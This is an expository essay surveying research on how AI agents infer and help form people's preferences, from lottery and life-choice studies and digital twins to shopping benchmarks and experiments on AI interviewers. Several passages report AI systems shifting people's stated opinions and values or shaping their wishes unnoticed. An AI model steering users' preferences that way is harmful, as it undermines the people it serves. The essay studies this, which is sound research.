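In their lottery experiment, Ellis and Huang judged AI agents by how well they matched participants' later choices. For each of 267 American participants, they compared an agent given 13 past choices with an agent given a written description, testing both on 13 new choices. Bonus payments depended partly on the agents' decisions, so participants had a reason to write clearly.

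The agent given a participant's past choices matched 74% of the later ones, and the agent given the written description matched 71%. The difference is statistically significant but small, about two extra correct predictions for every five participants. An agent that knew nothing about the participant matched 65%, because some lotteries are better than others, so the past choices added nine points and the description added six. A standard economic formula for risk aversion, fitted to the same 13 choices, did as well as the language model.

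Two choices were enough to equal the written description if they were between closely matched lotteries or came from a set designed to expose departures from standard decision theory. Two easy choices were not enough, because nearly everybody answers those the same way.

The descriptions did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write a description from each participant's choices, an agent using that text matched 73%. A written description can evidently hold most of the information, but participants left it out of theirs. Claude's descriptions were more than six times as long and referred to expected value, while participants wrote about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning. Descriptions written by GPT-5.4, however, worked no better than the participants' own.

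The agents matched participants' choices less often when those participants had more complicated attitudes to risk. Someone might take a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but also take a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so under standard theory someone who prefers the $30 in the first pair should also prefer it in the second. Ellis and Huang counted how many of four such departures from the theory each participant showed. Each departure lowered the match rate by about 4.1 points for the agent with the description and by 2.6 for the agent with the choices. Among participants who showed none, the two agents did about equally well.

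The participants also had to pick one of the agents to decide for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Most picked the agent they expected to be more accurate, but their expectations were not very accurate. On average, those who chose the agent with their own written description expected it to be more accurate than the other, but it was less accurate. So a person's confidence in an AI agent is weak evidence that the agent can predict what they want.

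For some participants, the description and the choices pointed to different lotteries. In these cases, agents given both chose the lottery that matched the description 67% of the time when running on Claude and 49% of the time when running on GPT-5.4. The preference an agent infers can therefore depend on which company's model it uses.

Participants never faced exactly the same pair twice, so the experiment can't show how close 74% is to the best possible score. If people would have repeated only 80% of their own choices, that score had little room to improve.

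### Choosing between two lives

A larger study, *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), did measure how often people repeat their own choices. The researchers showed 2,907 Americans pairs of short life stories, each covering a person's work, family, income and death, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They randomly varied details such as income and age at death, and weighted the sample to resemble the US adult population. They then gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs. The human results were unpublished at the time, so the model could not have learned them from its training data.

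Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and about 68% when it reasoned first, so its answer is a better guide to a stranger's choice than another person's answer is.

Part of the model's advantage is that its answers are less erratic, so the advantage doesn't mean that it understands people better than they understand each other. Respondents who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their choice only 74% of the time. The researchers explain this by assuming that people answer from a real preference about 70% of the time and at random otherwise. Both answers then reflect a real preference with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In the remaining 51% of cases, the answers match half the time by chance, which gives 0.49 + 0.255, or about 74%.

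After removing this noise, the researchers estimate that 80% of people truly prefer the more popular life in an average pair. They estimate that GPT-5.4 identifies the more popular life in 86% to 92% of pairs, with standard errors of about 12 points, so its accuracy could be nearly perfect or noticeably lower than estimated.

People's choices imply how much income they would give up for a longer life or a less gruelling job, and GPT-5.4's immediate answers implied amounts within 50% of theirs. When the model reasoned first, it predicted choices better, but the amounts it implied were off by 50% to 150%. Which story came first also affected the model's immediate answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

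These results concern what Americans typically prefer. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they cannot establish whether a model can reveal a specific individual's preferences. They gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, sex, marital status and number of children, and then added the respondent's answers to eight questions about matters such as work, risk and money. Neither helped much. An agent that relied on such a model would serve the majority well but would keep choosing lives that the other 20% don't prefer.

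### Digital twins

Eight questions may be too few. A digital twin is a simulation of a particular person, built from their own answers so that it can answer new questions as they would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, starting with their life story. Participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later.

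An early version of the work reported that the twins reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The researchers have since rerun the simulations on a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives results for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers withheld each answer from the twin predicting it.

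| Source of the prediction | Same answer as the participant | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Twin built from demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Twin built from the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Twin built from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

The last column reports what *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls normalised accuracy, a common score for twins that divides the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If a twin agrees with 74% of someone's answers and that person repeats 80% of them, the twin scores 0.74 / 0.80 = 0.925. This adjustment is sensible, because a twin shouldn't be expected to match a person better than the person does. But a score of 0.925 doesn't mean that the twin has captured 92.5% of what makes the person who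 they are, though it is easy to read it that way.

One reason is that giving everybody the most common answer already earns 0.75 in the table, without any knowledge of the individual. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between that score and the person's own consistency the twin closes. The best twin closes 13.5 of the 20.2 points, or about two thirds, while the twin built from demographics closes about a twentieth.

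A score of 1 also doesn't mean that a twin is perfectly accurate. If people answer two-option questions partly at random, as in the life-story study, someone who repeats 80% of their answers would be answering from a real preference about 77% of the time. A twin that correctly identified all their real preferences would match about 89% of their answers and score 1.11. It would score above 1 because randomness affects both of the answers compared in the retest, but only one of the two compared when testing the twin.

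*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits each person's answer to a question into the average answer and that person's deviation from it. Someone may like jazz more than most people and coriander less, and a model simulating that person has to predict those deviations. On all four public datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone beat the language model's individual predictions, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

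The deviations might have been random, and so impossible to predict. One dataset, Twin-2K-500, made it possible to check, because about 2,000 people had answered some of the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in deviations was stable, while the twins' predictions accounted for about 5%. Most of the stable part concerned particular questions, like the jazz and the coriander, rather than a general habit of answering high or low. The twins' predictions recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

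These twins look good by the usual ratio, which divides their accuracy by the participants' own consistency. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) puts their accuracy at 71.7% and the ratio at about 88%. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for personality questionnaires, where models with a low average error often made predictions close to what one would guess for anybody.

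The obvious remedy is to train the model on people's answers, but Ahn and colleagues found that this made it worse at predicting which person would give which answer, even though its answers varied almost as much as real people's do. A crowd of such twins could therefore look realistic even if hardly any of them resembled the person it was modeled on.

The best evidence that twins can capture an individual's preferences comes from Park and colleagues, whose twins clearly did better than guessing the most common answer. These twins also agreed with their own person more often (73%) than with a simulation that knew nothing about anyone (64%). The subject matter probably explains part of the difference from other studies. The General Social Survey asks largely about politics, religion and family, and for about half the questions, participants had either given the answer in their interviews or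 said enough for it to be inferred. Ahn and colleagues' twins likewise did far better on people's support for policies than on other topics. A person's political opinions tend to go together, but they reveal little about unrelated preferences, such as whether that person likes coriander.

In economic games with money at stake, twins predicted people's choices no better than guessing the average choice for everyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for guessing the average. Participants' own repeat choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The twins tended to choose whatever earned the most money, while people were often more generous or more trusting. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), a market research study, also found that twins gave more deliberate, reasoned answers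 than the people they copied. A shopping agent built from an interview might therefore predict its owner's politics quite well but spend their money in a more calculating way than they would.

### Answers that change

All of these scores depend on the retest, and people often answer the same question differently the second time. Using 59 surveys, Jenke and King (2026) estimate in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* that about 25% of answers change, even when nothing relevant has happened in between and people don't remember the first time. In a talk on the paper, King attributed a large part of this instability to randomness intrinsic to people, whereas researchers have usually blamed badly written questions or respondents who have no real preference. If King is right, better questions will not remove that part.

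People's moral judgments can also be inconsistent. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session, for up to five sessions within two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared twice in each session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so more often when some considerations favored one patient and some favored the other.

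Some of this was gradual change in people's preferences. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The trend was weak overall (a correlation of −0.12) but stronger in some people. The researchers also split the group at the median on two measures, how often people changed their answers and how much their fitted models changed. Individually trained models made errors 16 percentage points more often for people in the less stable half on both measures than for people in the more stable half on both. Predictions for the less stable group also got worse over time in three of four tests.

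A system should drop old answers if someone has changed their mind (drift), but average over the answers if they are merely inconsistent (noise). It is often impossible to determine which has happened from the choices alone. Many participants relied on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were tired. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, because people who took longer to answer were, if anything, slightly less consistent. Keswani and colleagues conclude that systems need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices, though the choice blindness results suggest that those reasons will need checking too.

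The study covered two weeks of hypothetical decisions by people who don't allocate kidneys. It can't show how much moral preferences change over years, or whether transplant doctors' preferences would be more stable.

### The same word for different preferences

People can state a preference that is stable and sincere, and that they endorse, without specifying what an AI system should do. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

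Most people who wanted truthfulness wrote only a word or two, such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who said more meant quite different things by it. Some wanted the AI to present every side and let them decide. Others wanted reliable sources, preferably "the consensus of groups of experts". A smaller group looked to scientific procedures such as peer review, and some wanted knowledge even when it is unpopular or offends "political correctness".

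Suppose three of these people ask whether a fashionable diet works. The first wants the arguments for and against, the second wants the view of the medical bodies, and the third suspects the medical bodies of suppressing something. All three would approve a profile that described them as valuing truthfulness, and it would be correct, but it wouldn't show which of three replies each would choose. A reward model fitted to their pooled choices would favor the most popular reply and might appear to have learned what truthfulness is.

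The answers averaged about 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as first thoughts. Two people who sorted the answers into values agreed only moderately, and the researchers didn't count how many respondents held each view of truth. The paper shows that the word "truth" covers incompatible wishes, but not how often those wishes would conflict in practice. Many respondents wanted one thing by default and another on request, a preference they couldn't express through a single choice between two replies.

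### One pattern of behaviour, opposite preferences

A system could predict every choice a person will ever make and still not identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in a formal setting in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents the person's wants, and a planner, which contains all their habits, biases and mistakes. The planner turns the wants into actions, and an observer sees only those actions.

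Suppose a man always drinks whisky in the evening if the bottle is on the table, and tea if it is in the cupboard. At least five accounts of what he wants fit this behavior.

| What he wants | How he turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| Tea, always | Gives in to temptation when he sees the bottle |
| Whisky, always | Can't be bothered to open the cupboard |
| Whisky when it is on the table, tea when it isn't | Chooses perfectly |
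| Tea when the bottle is on the table, whisky when it isn't | Always picks what he wants least |
| Nothing in particular | Acts from habit alone |

Watching him for another year would not help, because every account predicts the same behavior every evening. But a household robot needs to know which account is true, because it should put the bottle away if the first is right and set it out if the second is.

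The general theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The one-line proof is to define a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Unless we assume some limit on how irrational a person may be, we can't use their behaviour to rule out any account of what they want.

Scientists usually choose the simplest explanation that fits in cases like this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this approach fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The last three accounts in the table are very short once the behaviour is known. For example, "He wants whatever he does" adds almost nothing to a description of what he does. The sensible accounts are longer because they have to specify how strong the temptation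 is, when it occurs and what he would do without it. Reversing both the wants and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't even use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

The two researchers prove the claim about short explanations, assuming a reasonable choice of programming language. They conjecture that sensible explanations must be longer, and support this with informal arguments. One is that people have tried for centuries, without success, to find a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes.

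The result matters less when an agent only has to do what its owner would have done, because it can copy the owner's behaviour without knowing the reasons for it. The lottery agents had this task. When a participant's choices violated standard decision theory, the agent scored a point for violating it in the same way, whether the participant would have called that a mistake or a considered attitude to risk. The problem arises when the system has to make better choices than the person, or act in a situation the person has never faced.

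Armstrong and Mindermann accept that inferring preferences must be possible in practice, because people routinely work out what others want and often agree about it. They conclude that people rely on shared assumptions about what is reasonable to want and what counts as an ordinary mistake, and that AI systems will need such assumptions built in because no amount of observation can supply them.

Later papers study how strong these assumptions have to be. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes a system that learns people's biases from data, assuming that they plan close to optimally, which rules out someone who always picks what they want least. The approach showed some promise, but only on simple problems with simulated people. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) examines what happens if the assumptions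 are slightly wrong. In theory, a tiny error in the model of how people choose can produce a large error in the estimate of what they want. But this requires a rather contrived case, and in the experiments the estimated rewards kept improving as the model of human behaviour improved.

These replies make the practical outlook better than the theorem alone would suggest, but they leave open how to choose between the first two accounts of the whisky drinker, since weakness of will and laziness are both ordinary. Even if the robot asks him and he says at breakfast that he would rather drink tea, it still has to assume that what he says in the morning counts for more than what he does at night.

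## How an AI can help a person form a preference

Someone buying hiking boots for the first time has no preference about most features of a boot, so an AI agent has to help them form preferences as well as measure the ones they already have. If the conversation left their preferences unchanged, the agent would have failed.

Saracay and colleagues built a model of such users called CoPref, short for "co-constructed preferences". It simulates a shopper who forms preferences during the conversation, in line with the construction view. In their example, a shopper looking for boots gives the agent a size, a price and a colour. She doesn't know that boots run narrow or wide, or that the depth of the lugs, the rubber studs on the sole, affects which terrain she can safely walk on, so she can't give a useful answer if the agent asks how deep the lugs should be.

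### Questions, examples and explanations

CoPref sorts features by what a person needs before she can form a preference about them, using categories economists developed in the 1970s to classify products. A shopper can state her preference on a search feature, such as price or size, as soon as the agent asks. With an experience feature, she knows what she likes only when she sees examples. With a credence feature, she first needs a technical explanation, as most people would to choose between viscose and lyocell fabric. Economists applied the same classification to every buyer, but CoPref lets it vary from person to person, so the lug depth of a shoe might be a search feature for a mountain guide and a credence feature for a beginner.

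At every turn the shopper has a preference state, which is the set of features on which she has formed a preference so far. Suppose that width is an experience feature for our beginner and lug depth is a credence feature. A conversation might go like this:

| What the agent does | Her preference state afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Size, price |
| Asks which colour she prefers | Size, price, colour |
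| Asks what lug depth she wants | Size, price, colour |
| Shows a narrow boot and a wide one, pointing out the difference | Size, price, colour, width |
| Explains how lug depth affects safety on different terrain | Size, price, colour, width, lug depth |

One suitable message always adds a feature to the shopper's state, and she never drops it. At the end, she judges the agent's recommendations only by the features in her state. If the agent had stopped after the colour question and then shown her the ideal pair, she might still have chosen a similar pair that was too narrow.

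To test these ideas on people, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 volunteers, recruited by word of mouth, to imagine buying a sweater. For each of ten features, including price, neckline and material, the volunteers could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for examples on some features and explanations on others. Volunteers stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Gender was the only feature for which everyone gave the same type of response.

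The researchers counted a preference as "unlocked" if the participant typed anything into the answer box. That is a weak test, given that people will name a price for listening to an unpleasant noise after seeing an arbitrary number. They didn't check whether participants would have answered differently after seeing other examples, or whether they held the same view a week later. Asking for help also took only a click, so some people with a rough preference may have asked out of curiosity. The study is decent evidence that shoppers often want more than questions, but much weaker evidence that examples and explanations gave them lasting preferences.

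### A shopping test with one right answer

The CoShop benchmark tests AI agents on simulated CoPref shoppers, 100 for each of three catalogues of clothes, films and books. Each shopper is modelled on a real customer, and the target is the last item the customer bought or rated highly. The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. A language model playing the shopper then picks one, using only the preferences in the shopper's final state. The agent succeeds if the model picks the target.

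Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but only 27.6% of the time with CoPref shoppers. None of the five models exceeded 56% on any catalogue. The score fell for two reasons. The model had only five turns to cover dozens of features, and shoppers needed examples or explanations before they could answer questions about some of them. GPT-5.2's results help to separate the two effects. It scored 57.0% when shoppers could answer any question and 27.7% when they needed examples or explanations for some features, so that need alone roughly halved its score.

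The agents asked many questions and showed many items, but they didn't volunteer explanations of technical features, so their shoppers never formed a preference on any credence feature. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and used a fifth of its questions to confirm things shoppers had already said. Agents also tended to describe an item by the features the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with full catalogue entries, GPT-4.1 mini's shoppers formed 61% of their preferences instead of 44%, and its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone building a shopping agent, because the change doesn't require a better model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may well score higher.

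Part of the failure comes from how the researchers built the simulated shoppers. They inferred from purchase records which features each shopper understood. They classed a feature as a search feature if the customer chose it much more often than its share of the catalogue would suggest, and as a credence feature if it was rare in the catalogue. By this rule, the author's name is a credence feature for all 100 book buyers. A simulated reader who wants a novel by a particular writer can't ask for one until the agent has explained something about authors, a problem real readers don't have.

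### Preferences scripted in advance

The deeper problem with CoPref as a model of how people form preferences is that every simulated shopper has a target item from the start, which determines what she will prefer on every feature. If the target boot is wide, she will prefer wide boots as soon as she learns about width, even if the agent showed her nine narrow pairs and praised them all. The conversation affects when she learns her preference but not what it is. So despite its name, CoPref still makes the discovery assumption, except that the shopper discovers her fixed preferences gradually.

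Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real people revise and forget their preferences, while CoPref shoppers don't. But even if the shoppers could forget, each would still have a fixed target item. A misleading recommendation can make a CoShop shopper pick the wrong item, but the agent can't change which item is right for her. The benchmark therefore can't detect an agent that talks people into wanting something. It also counts choosing any item other than the target as a failure, although someone choosing among 37,570 items of clothing would presumably have been happy with more than one.

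Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make this assumption more explicitly in *DiscoverLLM*. They train writing and drawing assistants on simulated users whose wishes form a tree, from general to specific. A user might know only that she wants a poem about an animal. If the assistant drafts one about a dog, she realises that the poem should be about a pet. She can then ask only for another kind of pet, until a later draft, perhaps, helps her realise that it should be about a cat. The assistant earns a point for each wish she discovers and loses up to a point for a long reply.

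To build each tree, a language model lists everything that a finished work contains and then makes the list vaguer step by step. The simulated user starts from the vaguest version and works back towards a poem that already exists. Kim and colleagues say that they model "discovery rather than construction", so the assistant can reveal only what the user was already disposed to want. They add that real users may start with no direction, which would give the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. The same scoring rule would reward an assistant for every wish it had given such a user.

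They also looked for changes of mind in conversations with 75 real people, who wrote stories, poems or essays with an assistant. Only four of the conversations contained a genuine reversal of preference. This supports the simplifying assumption that people keep the wishes they discover, at least in sessions of about 15 minutes. It doesn't show that people had those wishes beforehand, because a writer whom the assistant steered in the first minute, and who then kept to that direction, would also show no reversal.

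Another benchmark, *ACCORD* (2026), covers more of the ways people's wants change while they shop or book travel. Some of its simulated users hold a preference but don't mention it, some are willing to compromise, and some want something unavailable and have to settle for an alternative. The most relevant cases are "triggered" preferences, which a user forms only after the agent mentions a particular fact. For example, a runner may not know that some shoes contain carbon-fibre plates until the agent shows her a pair, and then decide she wants them.

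Agents did badly on triggered preferences. In the shopping test, five models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 out of 1 on them, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 on firm preferences that users hadn't mentioned. The lower scores come from only about 35 triggered preferences across 100 shopping scenarios, so the ranking of the models is unreliable, but the gap between the two kinds of preference is wide. Instructing agents to declare before each step whether they were unsure what the user wanted did not consistently improve results.

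However, *ACCORD* also fixes the outcome in advance. It picks a product at random, invents a user who would want it, and turns some of the product's more obscure features into triggered preferences. The runner wants carbon plates because the target shoe has them. A real runner might hear about the plates and decide that they sound uncomfortable, or want them only because the agent made them sound fast. In *ACCORD*, mentioning the plates is always right if the script contains them. The score therefore measures how well an agent brings up relevant facts, which is worth measuring, but not how the user weighs those facts afterwards.

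### Satisfied users who check less

Without a target, a benchmark needs some other standard of success. Satisfaction is the easiest to collect, and Kim and colleagues measured it in their study of real writers. Of those who used the specially trained assistant, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original model instructed to help users explore. If the three groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% would be one person. Several participants praised the trained assistant for anticipating what they wanted, but they might have said the same of an assistant that had shaped their wishes without their noticing.

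*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete reason for caution, based on an experiment with clarifying questions. In it, 180 people were given everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Half received an AI assistant's recommendation straight away, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. In one scenario, a new smart lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the person wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it, then recommended a lock that suited their answer but took two weeks to arrive.

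People who answered the questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and asked for fewer changes based on taste. But they also spent less time reading the recommendation, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81, and accepted more faulty recommendations unchanged.

| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

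Among people who had answered questions, the effect was strongest on the topics the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake on one of those topics and pointed out the mistake in 23% of cases, compared with 43% and 37% when the mistake was elsewhere. Their general trust in the assistant was not measurably higher, which suggests that they regarded those topics as settled. Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations, which their experiment can't separate. Answering a question may make people feel that the assistant has dealt with that part of the task, or a recommendation that reflects their own choice may look carefully considered to them.

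The decisions were hypothetical, and people might read more carefully when choosing an apartment they would live in. Participants also chose between two options whose advantages and drawbacks were spelled out, so they needed less help than our boot buyer. She might be more vulnerable to mistakes, because she would rely on the agent's explanation of lug depth to judge its recommendation. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants should double-check the parts of an answer they have asked about and prompt users to compare the result with their requirements. A benchmark's satisfaction score can therefore rise while people accept more mistakes.

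### Judgments made after reflection

A second standard is the person's own judgment after they have thought the matter through. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) uses this standard to build a separate reward model for each person. In its first study, 21 participants watched a simulated farm worker pick apples and collect rubbish among other workers' orchards, and decided whether it was behaving respectfully.

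The system showed each participant a varied set of examples and asked for comments. A language model then guessed which features the participant was relying on and suggested others to consider. If this changed the participant's idea of respect, they could go back and revise their comments. After that, the system looked for the new example it was least sure about, using the formula

uncertainty = 1 − |probability of "respectful" − probability of "disrespectful"|

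An example rated 55% to 45% has an uncertainty of 0.9, while one rated 95% to 5% has an uncertainty of 0.1, so the system would ask about the first. The finished reward model was a language model that read the whole conversation and judged new cases.

Participants had different ideas of respect. One person cared only about whether the worker stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features. With respectful and disrespectful cases weighted equally, the reflective version matched 68% of participants' judgments, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and the two versions matched 65% and 53% of their judgments. But these participants agreed with one another more, and a small conventional model trained on 30 of a person's judgments reached 79%. Reflection seems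 most useful when people differ and the system can ask each of them only a few questions.

Unlike a CoPref shopper, these participants could change their minds. Seven of the 21 revised their earlier comments, and Blair and colleagues report that the system's guesses and suggestions "actively shaped" how people defined respect. This makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret, because participants judged the test cases after the dialogue. The system may have scored better because reflection helped people explain themselves, or because it had suggested features that they then used. Researchers could test this by having some participants judge the test cases both before and after the dialogue. If the gain came mainly from better explanations, the reflective version should also predict the earlier judgments better than the comparison system does.

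### Comparing different conversations

A model without a fixed target could also measure how much a preference depends on accidents of the conversation. Suppose 200 first-time buyers are looking for boots, and each is randomly assigned to see either wide or narrow boots first. Both groups eventually see the same boots and hear the same facts. If 80% of the first group choose a wide pair but only 30% of the second do, the order has changed the choice of at least half the buyers. If the figures are 62% and 60%, the order has made little difference overall, although it may still have moved some buyers toward wide boots and others toward narrow ones. CoShop can't currently run this test because its rules make the preferred width the same in both groups.

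Similar results in both groups would not be enough, because an agent that never mentioned cheap boots would steer everybody the same way. So a benchmark would also have to score what the buyers had learned, such as whether they could say what deep lugs are for and which kinds of boot they had turned down. Saracay and colleagues note that Murakhovs'ka and others had already measured how much a sales chatbot taught its customers in a 2023 study. The most direct evidence would come from asking buyers again after a few hikes, when they know how the boots feel. That would take months and real boots, whereas a simulated shopper with a target costs almost nothing to run.

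## How being questioned by an AI changes the answers

Researchers have run tests much like the one proposed for first-time boot buyers, but on political opinions and personal values. They randomly varied how an AI system questioned people, then compared the answers. The AI systems were not instructed to change anyone's mind, but some answers changed. Most of the changes were small, and part of the effect appears even when people only have to explain themselves in a text box.

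### An interview before or after the survey question

Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, asked 2,243 American adults how far they agreed that undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally if they met certain requirements, and whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the United States. Each question had seven possible answers. The researchers, at Ohio State University, the University of Houston and the survey firm CloudResearch, randomly split participants into five groups.

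| Group | What people did on each policy |
|---|---|
| Question only | Answered the survey question |
| Question, then "why?" | Answered it, then wrote why they held that position |
| Question, then AI | Answered it, then discussed the policy with an AI interviewer |
| AI, then question | Discussed the policy with the AI, then answered the question |
| AI only | Discussed the policy with the AI |

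The interviewer was a language model instructed to ask at most three follow-up questions, to probe for specific reasons and not to ask leading questions.

People who talked to the AI before answering were more in favour of legal status than those who answered straight away, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57). This is the difference we would see if about a third of them had moved one step towards support. The two groups' answers about tariffs did not measurably differ.

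The 0.35 may not be due to the AI. No group wrote down its reasons unaided before answering, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the interviewer from the effect of stopping to think. The group interviewed by the AI also read a different introduction to the survey question, which said that they had now discussed the issue and "thought it through". People who read that may feel they owe a considered answer, and may choose whichever answer sounds more considered.

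The interviews held after people answered the question are easier to interpret, because another group got the fixed "why?" instead of an interview. Later in the survey, after questions about personality and politics, people answered the two policy questions again. The table compares the two groups that explained their first answers with the group that did not.

| Difference from the question-only group | After a fixed "why?" | After an AI interview |
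|---|---|---|
| Changed their immigration answer | 6 points more often | 13 points more often |
| Changed their tariff answer | 3 points more often | 8 points more often |
| Moved away from the middle on immigration | 0.057 steps | 0.064 steps |
| Moved away from the middle on tariffs | 0.024 steps | 0.045 steps |

The AI interview changed more answers than the fixed question did, but on immigration the fixed question produced nearly half as many extra changes as the interview. The movement towards the extremes was tiny, at 0.064, which is equivalent to a net six people in a hundred moving one step outwards. The fixed question produced almost the same figure on immigration, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the AI made people more extreme than an ordinary "why?" would have.

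*AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), a press summary from IDEA, the Ohio State institute behind the work, reports the 0.064 and the 0.045 as effects of talking to the AI. It leaves out the comparison with the fixed question, so readers can easily miss it.

The AI clearly affected the reasons people gave. Those it interviewed wrote more than twice as much as people who got the fixed question, and gave on average 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. The reasons also depended on whether the interview or the survey question came first. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if they had answered the survey question first, and protecting jobs if they had done the interview first. A system that treats people's reasons as evidence of what they care about would reach different conclusions about these two groups,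 even though the researchers had formed them at random.

The interviewer seems to have rarely argued with people. An automated check flagged it for correcting them in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back in about 5%, and a closer look suggested that even these figures were too high. The interviewer did break its instructions in about half of the interviews, but nearly always by asking two questions at once. Austin and colleagues also looked for kinds of people who were easier to influence. They made 588 comparisons and found 22 apparent differences, fewer than the roughly 29 expected by chance.

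They conclude that researchers have "no clear answer about which constitutes a 'true' attitude", the quick response or the one that follows an interview. The quick response, too, depends on what happened to be on the person's mind, so there is no special reason to treat it as the true one.

### A thinking partner that names no values

Opinions on a single policy may be easy to change because people have rarely thought about the policy, but values such as ambition or loyalty ought to be steadier. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a short conversation with a language model changes which values people put first.

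They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, one at a time, that people had posted online. In one, someone has to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city, although their partner likes the city where they live now. Participants wrote advice for each person and then filled in a values questionnaire, rating how much they resembled 19 briefly described people on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers grouped most of the ratings under four headings and combined them into one score:

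personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

Openness to change covers independence and novelty; self-enhancement, success and power; conservation, tradition and security; and self-transcendence, concern for others. The 4 and the 3 are the numbers of questionnaire items under each heading. Someone whose ratings average 4.5 for openness to change, 3.5 for self-enhancement, 4 for conservation and 5 for self-transcendence scores 4.07 − 4.5, or −0.43, which is a typical starting score in this study and slightly on the social side.

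AI was involved only in the second dilemma. Three groups of 50 discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. Each model had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and never recommend anything. The instructions did not name any values. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma.

Compared with the readers, personal focus rose by 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) among people who talked to ChatGPT, 0.38 points (0.46) with Claude and 0.31 points (0.37) with Gemini. These shifts moved the average in all three groups from the social side of the scale to the personal side. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences from the readers had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

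Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement. People's raw ratings of concern for others hardly changed, so they seem to have become more willing to endorse ambition without caring less about other people.

The comparison with the readers leaves several explanations open. People who talked to a model spent about 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma, so they may have thought about it more. A live model could also bring up new considerations, whereas the fixed text only restated those already in the dilemma. It is also unclear why the shift disappeared. The third dilemma came a few minutes later and was about something else, and either could be the reason.

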